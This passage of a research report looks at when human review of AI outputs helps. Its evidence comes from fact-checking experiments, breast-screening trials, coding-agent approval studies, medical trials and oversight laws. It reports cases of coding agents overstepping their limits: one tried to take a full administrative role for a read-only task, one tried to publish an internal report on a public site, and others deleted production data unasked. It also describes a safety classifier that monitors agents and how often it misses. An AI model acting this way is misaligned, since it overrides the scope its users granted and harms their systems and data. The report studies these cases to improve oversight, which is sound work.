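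In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on screen. The researchers used the results to estimate *V*(*x*), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of *x*. They compared it with the accuracy of following the AI, which is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw the AI's figure, *V*(*x*) |
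|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and less accurate outside that range. The best design therefore automates the statements outside the range and sends the rest to people. Its accuracy is the largest of *V*(*x*), *x* and 1 − *x* for each statement, averaged over all statements. At the upper boundary, the AI was wrong 31% of the time and people were as accurate as the AI, which implies an *f*/*c* of about 0.45. The invented reviewer's ratio is 0.07, so she is far better than these participants at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

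The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI phrases it or which cases the software has already removed. A second stage tested this assumption with 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five designs. The researchers announced the plan beforehand in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024).

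| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people see the AI's figure on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automate confident cases; people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI signals | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact figure | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
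| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

In the first two rows, the average time counts automated statements as zero, and the accuracy on those statements comes from the AI's calibrated probabilities. All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people without AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people.

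The AI alone would have been right on 73.3% of statements. People who decided every statement with its help did no better. The best design improved on the AI's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, which took about 33 minutes of human work per 100 statements, or about 21 minutes for each additional correct answer.

Automating the cases where the AI was confident helped because participants too often preferred their own mistaken view in those cases. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas getting people to weight the AI's figure properly would have added only 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its figure was 50%, though this did little harm to their judgment. On the uncertain cases, they could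 look up information the AI lacked.

Showing people the AI's figure on those uncertain cases added 0.2 points, which is well within chance. A probability between 33% and 69% is weak evidence about whether a statement is true, and *V*(*x*) was nearly flat across that range. If people are right about 64% of the time whether the AI's figure is 45% or 65%, showing them the figure can't improve their average much. People who judged every case gained about 3.5 points from seeing the AI's figures, because those included the confident ones. Three signals, equivalent to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", helped them as much as exact percentages.

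The researchers also calculated what software could achieve by merging each participant's stated probability with the AI's. The result was 75.3%, so selective automation had already captured nearly all the available gain. This may not hold for people with operational context. The participants were amateurs answering questions about public facts, and none of them had information comparable to an operator's knowledge that a sensor was replaced that morning. If the utility automated every alarm on which its systems were confident, it would lose the operator's knowledge in those cases.

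### What a better model changed

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. For the 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web search. They applied *V*(*x*) from the first stage to the newer model's probabilities for 5,000 of the statements, without running new sessions with people.

| Estimate for 5,000 statements | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
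|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's figure | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best design | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best design's advantage over full automation, calculated from unrounded figures, shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.4. People would still review about one statement in seven, but most of these are near the edge of the range, where a person is barely better than the AI. Gaining one correct answer would take about 35 human judgments, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. Leaving every decision to people, which was slightly better than full automation with the old model, would be more than 3 points worse with the new one.

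The newer model's results also show the limits of using confidence to trigger human review. The model was wrong on 13.6% of statements. Its error rate on the statements sent to people must be between 31% and 50%, so roughly half to two-thirds of its errors were on statements that the best design would automate.

These estimates are uncertain. The researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that in 12 the official answer was wrong or ambiguous, so the model's real error rate could be less than half the measured 13.6%. People may also help less than *V*(*x*) implies, because in the experiment they could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't. If a model is still uncertain about a statement after its own search, a person's search probably won't settle it either.

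### How many readers a breast scan gets

A less drastic option, which has been tested in breast screening practice, is to have a person see every case but give some cases more attention. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each scan. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the others. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans.

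About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means about 110 readings per 100 women, 45% fewer than the 200 needed for standard double reading. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the measured reduction in the full trial was 44.2%. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the double-reading group.

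Screening can find more cancers and still miss others, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one (or within two years of a woman's last screening). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final figures for nearly 106,000 randomly assigned women. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the other group had 1.76.

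The Lancet's press text, reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), presents this as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. It shows that halving the reading for most scans was acceptably safe on this measure, but does not establish whether doing so prevented interval cancers.

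Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures need careful interpretation because they depend on how many cancers doctors diagnosed in total, which was 420 in the AI group and 355 in a control group of almost the same size. Some of this difference may disappear as later screening finds more cancers in the control group, and some of the extra cancers in the AI group might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

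The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from the effect of marking them. A single reader who sees the AI's marks may do better than one who doesn't, so a programme that copied only the sorting might not get the same results. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the trial used one AI system and one type of scanner. In the press text that ecancer reproduces, Gommers says the results don't support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every scan.

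### What arbitrators do when AI and radiologist disagree

Some programmes are considering a bigger change, replacing the second reader with AI. In Britain, when two readers disagree about whether to recall a woman for further tests, the case goes to arbitration. This resembles the tie-breaker arrangement, except that arbitrators see the earlier opinions. Some earlier studies of AI in breast screening left out arbitration, and others simulated it. Warren and colleagues had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases. The cases came from past scans of about 45,600 women at two London centres, so the decisions affected no one's care.

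After arbitration, the process with AI was about as accurate as the one with two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without it. Both sensitivities are low because the count includes cancers found up to 39 months after the scan.

The AI had seemed to offer much more before arbitration, but human reviewers dismissed most of the early warnings it added. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. Arbitration cut these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%. For cancers found at the next screening round, it cut the share flagged with AI from 34.0% to 8.1%.

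The arbitrators overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had wrongly recommended a recall, and in 93 where it was right. They avoided about 25 needless recalls for each cancer they passed over, so they weren't simply careless or hostile to the AI. By the break-even rule with unequal costs, their decisions did more good than harm if a delayed diagnosis is less than 25 times as bad as a needless recall. The AI had marked the right place for 48 of the 84 women whose cancer's location was on record, and counting only those cancers raises the ratio to nearly 50.

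Extra context may have contributed to the mistakes. Arbitrators had the woman's earlier scans in 75% of the 93 cases, compared with about half of all cases that went to arbitration with AI. The AI didn't use earlier scans. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators may have dismissed some correct warnings because they saw no change since the last scan, or because they knew the AI couldn't compare scans. The AI also gave no confidence figure, so arbitrators couldn't tell its strong warnings from its weak ones.

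Replacing the second reader removed some work and moved some to arbitration. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every proposed recall. Warren and colleagues put the net saving in reading time at 36% and 44%, but their counts imply a saving of about a third at each centre if an arbitration takes as long as five readings.

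One possible remedy is for a person to take another look at scans that only the AI flagged. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that doing this in live screening, after the routine double reading, found 11 more cancers, four of which arbitrators had already considered. Warren and colleagues mention another option, recalling a woman without arbitration when the AI is highly confident. That would apply the fact-checking result to medicine, but they didn't test it, and the gain would depend on how many needless recalls it caused.

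A much larger British trial will test how replacing the second mammogram reader with AI works in practice. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that it enrolls 700,000 women at 30 screening sites.

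## When human review adds little

A reviewer improves accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she creates, and six common conditions make that unlikely. An organisation may have other reasons to keep a reviewer, such as a legal duty, but it shouldn't rely on her to catch mistakes when several of these conditions hold.

### Six conditions that weaken review

Human review adds little when the reviewer has only the information the AI used and is no better at interpreting it. In the invented example, if an operator sees only the temperature record behind System A's 70% figure, agreeing changes nothing and disagreeing just replaces one interpretation of the record with another.

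When errors are rare, almost every output is correct, and a reviewer can make a correct output worse but not better. The hypothetical reviewer described earlier catches 70% of errors and overturns 5% of correct outputs. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, she would correct 7 errors and introduce about 500 over 10,000 reviews. Even if she never overturned a correct output, she would read about 1,400 cases for each error she corrected.

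Reviewers who get frequent requests develop approval fatigue, because approving a request unread saves time and, after a hundred harmless ones, is usually the right decision. They get no sign that their attention has slipped until a harmful request goes through.

Short deadlines stop reviewers from gathering their own evidence. If a hand-held temperature reading takes ten minutes and the reviewer has two, she has to decide from the data on the screen, which the AI has already used.

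If the AI is much more accurate than the human reviewer, most of their disagreements come from the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no cases and the reviewer is right on 80%, with independent errors. In 1,000 cases they disagree 230 times, and the AI is right in 190 of those. Unless the reviewer can tell which of the other 40 she got right, she will do best by always deferring to the AI, in which case her review has no effect.

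Finally, if an action is easy to undo, reviewing it may take more time than it saves, even when the reviewer catches errors. Suppose 2% of an agent's file edits are wrong and each takes a minute to reverse. Reversing them takes an average of 1.2 seconds per edit, so checking every edit for ten seconds takes over eight times as long. This assumes that somebody notices a bad edit before other work depends on it.

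### Approving a coding agent's commands

With coding agents, errors are often rare, requests for approval are frequent, and users have little time to review each one. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on its main paid plans. In this mode, a separate AI classifier checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic supported the change with a controlled comparison between the classifier and people.

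A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything harmful.

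| Dangerous commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, if either could have stopped a command alone. Adding a person to the classifier would have caught only 6 more commands in 1,053 sessions, raising the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points. If the testers' catches had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, rather than 6. This suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

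Each tester in this calculation also had to answer all the other prompts in the session, so someone who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better. But even early in a session, testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may be because people who click quickly see more prompts and so are overrepresented late in sessions. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized.

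Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a sensible person may approve a destructive command more readily in a test environment than on an employer's servers. The comparison counts only catches, so a check that blocked every command would score 100%. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly addresses this by reporting that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' real sessions.

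Data from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of single actions, and these rates don't measure how often users catch errors. Most single actions are safe, so approving 97% of them may be correct, and users may reject a sound plan because they want something else. A plan also gives users more to object to. If they objected to each step 3% of the time, independently, they would reject 39% of 16-step plans without reviewing any step more closely than they review a single action.

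Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so differences between users or their tasks may account for some of the gap. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

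Despite these results, Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In an earlier post, Anthropic conceded that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

### Why asking more often can catch less

After a missed error, an organisation may send its reviewers more cases. The larger caseload contains more errors, but reviewers catch a smaller share of them as they tire.

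| Requests a day (invented example) | AI errors among them | Catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most suspicious cases | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| 200 most suspicious cases | 26 | 50% | 13 |
| All 1,000 cases | 30 | 10% | 3 |

Sending a reviewer 200 requests instead of 50 puts 30% more errors in front of them but cuts the share they catch by more than a third, so they catch fewer errors overall. In Anthropic's study, the share of dangerous commands that reviewers caught after 50 prompts was less than a third of the share they caught early on. Reviewers that tired would have to see more than three times as many dangerous commands to catch as many as they did early on.

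Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, illustrates the effect with a simulation of 125 coding-agent actions that he labelled by hand. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20%. After *n* reviews:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With *C* at 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the software escalated 64% of all actions. At that rate, 42% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when it escalated everything. With *C* at 50, the best escalation rate was 72%, and 22% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when it escalated everything.

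Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real reviewers, and he says the result follows from that assumption. He also chose mostly hard cases, which is one reason so many dangerous actions got through. The simulation shows how the safest escalation rate can be below 100%, but organisations can't use its percentages to set their own rates.

Software practitioners who took part in the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described a similar decline. They said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. An organisation that gives an agent more freedom because people approved its last 500 actions may be relying on approvals given without thought.

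Approval prompts often lack the information a careful reviewer would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and taking more time wouldn't help a reviewer who can't see that code.

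Frequent prompts also lead people to switch review off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 43% of command-line users have created rules that let the agent run almost any code without asking, for instance by allowing every Python command. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check at all.

### Combinations compared with the better of the two

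Approving commands is only one kind of review. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

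People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, an organisation that cared only about measured performance would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

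The average hides a large difference between two situations. Where people were better than the AI, the combination improved on both, with a *g* of 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance, with a *g* of −0.54. One experiment used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
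| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, which would explain both rows.

The kind of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, combining people with AI reduced performance (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.19). That gain wasn't statistically significant, because only 34 results concerned creation, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Neither an explanation nor a confidence figure from the AI made a significant difference.

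The baseline is demanding, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its people or its AI will do better. Taking the higher of two measured scores also slightly inflates the baseline by chance when the scores are close. Still, an organisation that has tested both and found the AI clearly better can't cite this uncertainty.

Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover generative AI in an October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis*, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the results include the AI working alone, so more than nine in ten can't be used to tell whether the person improved on the AI.

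AI agents found the papers, extracted the numbers and ran the analysis for this update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. Errors by the agents could have shifted the estimate, but it is close to the one from the earlier manual review, which drew on almost entirely different studies.

### Doctors working with language models

Some recent medical trials allow a direct comparison because they also scored the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

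In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them revise. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and an AI system each assessed a case separately, and the system then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and differed. In an older trial, which Sánchez summarises, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4.

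| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin disease | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, general diagnosis | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Goh and colleagues, general diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |

The 87.5% comes from the counts of right and wrong answers that Chanda and colleagues report. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the gap between assisted clinicians and the AI was not statistically significant. AI assistance clearly helped the doctors in the three newer trials, but doctors with AI did not score higher than the AI alone in any of the four trials.

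Participants in the kidney trial lost the AI's advantage by not adopting its correct answers. When they started with a wrong answer and GPT-5 offered the right one, they adopted it in only 85 of 178 cases. Only 1 of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The group with AI also got fewer first answers right than the control group (25% compared with 37%), perhaps because they knew that help was coming. An organisation that records people's judgments before showing them AI output may therefore underestimate what they can do alone.

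We can treat the physicians in the skin disease study as reviewers of the AI's answers. The published counts imply that they ended up right in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, and wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. By the break-even rule, reviewers like these would improve results only if the AI were wrong more than about 24% of the time, and this one was wrong 12.5% of the time.

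Physicians were less likely to catch the AI's errors when they thought the sources it displayed supported its answer. When they started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the sources at random. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that people will catch errors because the system shows its evidence.

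A trial of rare-disease diagnosis found a similar problem with confidence. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned physicians to use either internet search alone or search plus a specialised model. Accuracy was 28% with search alone and 49% with both. But physicians with the model were highly confident in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% for those with search alone. A physician who is highly confident in a wrong diagnosis has little reason to order another test or ask a colleague.

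Nobody has established why doctors fail to match the models. Sánchez notes that Goh and colleagues' explanations, such as poor prompting and attachment to a first impression, remain untested. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat logs from two trials and found that doctors who pasted in the whole case scored no better than those who typed short queries. Incomplete input therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause.

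Written cases probably overstate how well the AI performs, because someone has already separated the relevant facts from most of the noise. A systematic review that Bentegeac and colleagues cite found that language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. A doctor seeing a patient can also get information the model lacks by examining the patient or asking another question.

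Better performance on written cases doesn't guarantee better care either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference was not significant. Failures were so rare that even a useful second opinion could have prevented only a few. The trial had no group that received AI decisions without a clinician, so it can't show what the clinicians contributed.

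### Where people still make a difference

People still seem to be needed in longer tasks. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. But intervening in a long task may involve redirecting the agent or supplying a missing fact. A developer who is indispensable for that kind of help can still catch almost nothing when asked to approve or reject a single command.

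Anthropic's own test of its classifier shows that users can help by clarifying what they have consented to. Of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes may or may not want it to overwrite the project's history. Asking her at that point gets information that the software doesn't have.

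People may also contribute more when they do a separate part of the work instead of checking all of it. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The studies also differed in other ways, so this is only an association. In the 2024 review, only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

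### What can replace a weak review

An organisation can prevent many harmful actions by limiting what a system can reach. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent setting up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped it, but if the agent's own credentials had been too limited to grant that role, the attempt would have failed without the classifier. Narrow permissions can also block the other routes an agent might try after one request is refused. In another incident, after an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

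Broad permissions can also reduce the number of prompts, but approving a whole session at once widens what the agent may do without a check, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Automatic approval inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, keeps the limits in place only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly. Anthropic adds that sandboxes need upkeep and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation.

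Making actions reversible reduces the harm from errors that get through. In auto mode, Claude Code can edit files inside a project without a check, because version control keeps earlier versions and lets the user inspect the changes later. A shared database has no such protection against deletion. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, so that people can save their attention for those they can't undo. In the invented example, the utility could let its software reduce the load on a suspect transformer, which the operator can reverse in minutes, and leave the decision about the outage to her.

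Automated checks can replace human review when there are many actions to check and the signs of danger are in the action itself. Anthropic's classifier starts with a quick filter that wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage re-examines only the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4%. It also clears some dangerous actions, so the share missed among the 52 real cases rises from 6.6% to 17%. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve a bad action. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

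Automated checks also miss some errors. The classifier in that test was a Claude model, so it may share errors with the agent it checks. A check from a different developer or a fixed rule would give more protection.

Sampled audits use the time people no longer spend on approvals. The operator who would have spent two minutes on each of 240 requests could instead spend half an hour on each of 16 cases the software has already settled.

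With all these substitutes, the more the system does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must take over. Mitchell and colleagues raise this difficulty, drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation in 1983. They want developers to add deliberate pauses and better displays, and employers to rotate reviewers and preserve their skills, although their paper doesn't test these measures. The utility could use its audits for practice by having the operator judge each sampled alarm from the original evidence before she sees the software's decision.

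## Showing that review works, and what the law requires

A reviewer who corrects few errors may still be worth keeping, because accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. Someone has to answer for the decision, and the person it affects may want to be heard. Several laws also require human involvement, though they differ on whether the review has to be effective. An organisation has to test its reviewers to find out whether they catch errors.

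### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Answering for a decision means explaining it, correcting it if it was wrong and accepting the consequences. If an outage order cuts power to a hospital, the utility in the invented example can't discipline System A, and a court can't question it. Naming a person for each decision ensures that somebody has to answer for it.

It is fair to hold that person responsible only for what she controlled. If the operator had two minutes and a confirm button, blaming her would punish her for how the utility designed her job. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises organisations to assign responsibility only to those who have control.

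Accountability doesn't always require someone to review each case. The manager who set the 25% threshold and let software order outages can answer for the results without seeing the alarms. She should answer for errors caused by the rule, while the operator should answer for ignoring a fact that only the operator knew.

Personal responsibility may also make reviewers more accurate. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on nuclear safety review, cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable missed fewer problems and followed wrong advice from automated systems less often. Merely being required to follow a procedure did not have this effect. Teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had missed, so a second signature may add little if each reviewer assumes the other has checked.

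People may also want human review so that they can be heard. Someone who loses a welfare benefit may want to explain her circumstances to a person who can change the decision, even if the answer stays the same. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) describes the argument that some decisions call for ethical and contextual judgment about an individual, which fixed rules can't supply. He also describes the concern that automated decisions threaten due process when people get no notice of them and no real chance to challenge them. He cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. He accepts, however, that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

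A silent check doesn't satisfy that wish, because a reviewer who approves a dismissal in ten seconds hasn't heard from the person affected. Giving a hearing to those who ask would satisfy it better and may also harm accuracy less. Suppose the hypothetical reviewer from earlier, who catches 70% of errors and overturns 5% of correct outputs, reviewed 1,000 decisions with a 3% error rate. She would add a net total of about 28 errors. If she instead heard 40 people who objected, and the AI was wrong about 10 of them, she would correct 7 errors and create one or two.

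### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful".

Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask, since they accept wrong advice, reject correct advice and usually make things worse when they override the system. Second, the promise of human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems. Agencies can point to the official who makes the final decision as a safeguard, and that official may then take the blame for errors the vendor or agency caused.

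In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, which predict reoffending, when sentencing defendants. The court acknowledged the tool was imperfect but relied on judges to use discretion with each score. If judges can't tell which scores are wrong, their discretion doesn't provide the protection the court assumed.

Green would keep people in these decisions, but he wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's judgments. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. Agencies couldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, whatever oversight they offered.

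One reply is that the evidence counts more against blanket rules than against review itself. Green acknowledges that child-welfare workers overrode many faulty scores. The randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, published after his article, found that child-protection teams made better decisions with a score they were free to ignore. Green's counts are also a poor guide to how common each approach is. Ten of the 41 documents concern American risk-assessment tools that he chose because they were controversial, and all ten emphasise discretion.

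Mitchell and colleagues share his doubt that overseers can meet the demands placed on them, but conclude that developers and employers should support them better. Better support could address the first flaw if tests showed that it worked, but not the second, because even a well-supported reviewer can lend legitimacy to a system that the agency should never have bought.

Green's alternative has limits too. Approval before launch, like any review of the rules, can't account for later events, and a vendor may update its model faster than a public body can review it. But an organisation can adopt his burden of proof without his whole procedure. If the utility's managers cite human review as a reason to trust the software, they should have to show that the reviewers catch errors.

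### What four laws ask for

None of these four laws sets a minimum catch rate, and they differ in how much they ask beyond a person's presence.

| Law | When it applies | Presence or effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers must make effective oversight possible |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Since May 2018 | Presence on a literal reading; regulators and the EU's top court ask for more |
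| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | Since February 2026 | Involvement must be meaningful if a decision is to escape the rules on automation |
| California, SB 947 | From July 2027 | A person must corroborate the output, but may use the same data |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) includes in this category systems used in hiring, credit scoring, medicine and parts of education and public administration. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to over-reliance and interpret the output correctly. The European Commission's *Article 14* page also lists the power to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system safely.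 Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Of the four laws, this one comes closest to requiring that oversight be effective. But overseers could still approve everything, even if the system has clear displays and a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments. Only an experiment can show whether people press an override button when they should, because a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

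Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watch list. The organisation can't act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Recital 73 of the Act, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. The article's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Police and border agencies are obvious users of this technology, so the exception could cover many of the cases where a false match does most harm.

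The benefit depends on how independent the two checks are. If each person confirms 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 9%. If the second person always follows the first, the figure stays at 30%. The rule also helps only with false matches, since nobody has to check the people the system failed to identify.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

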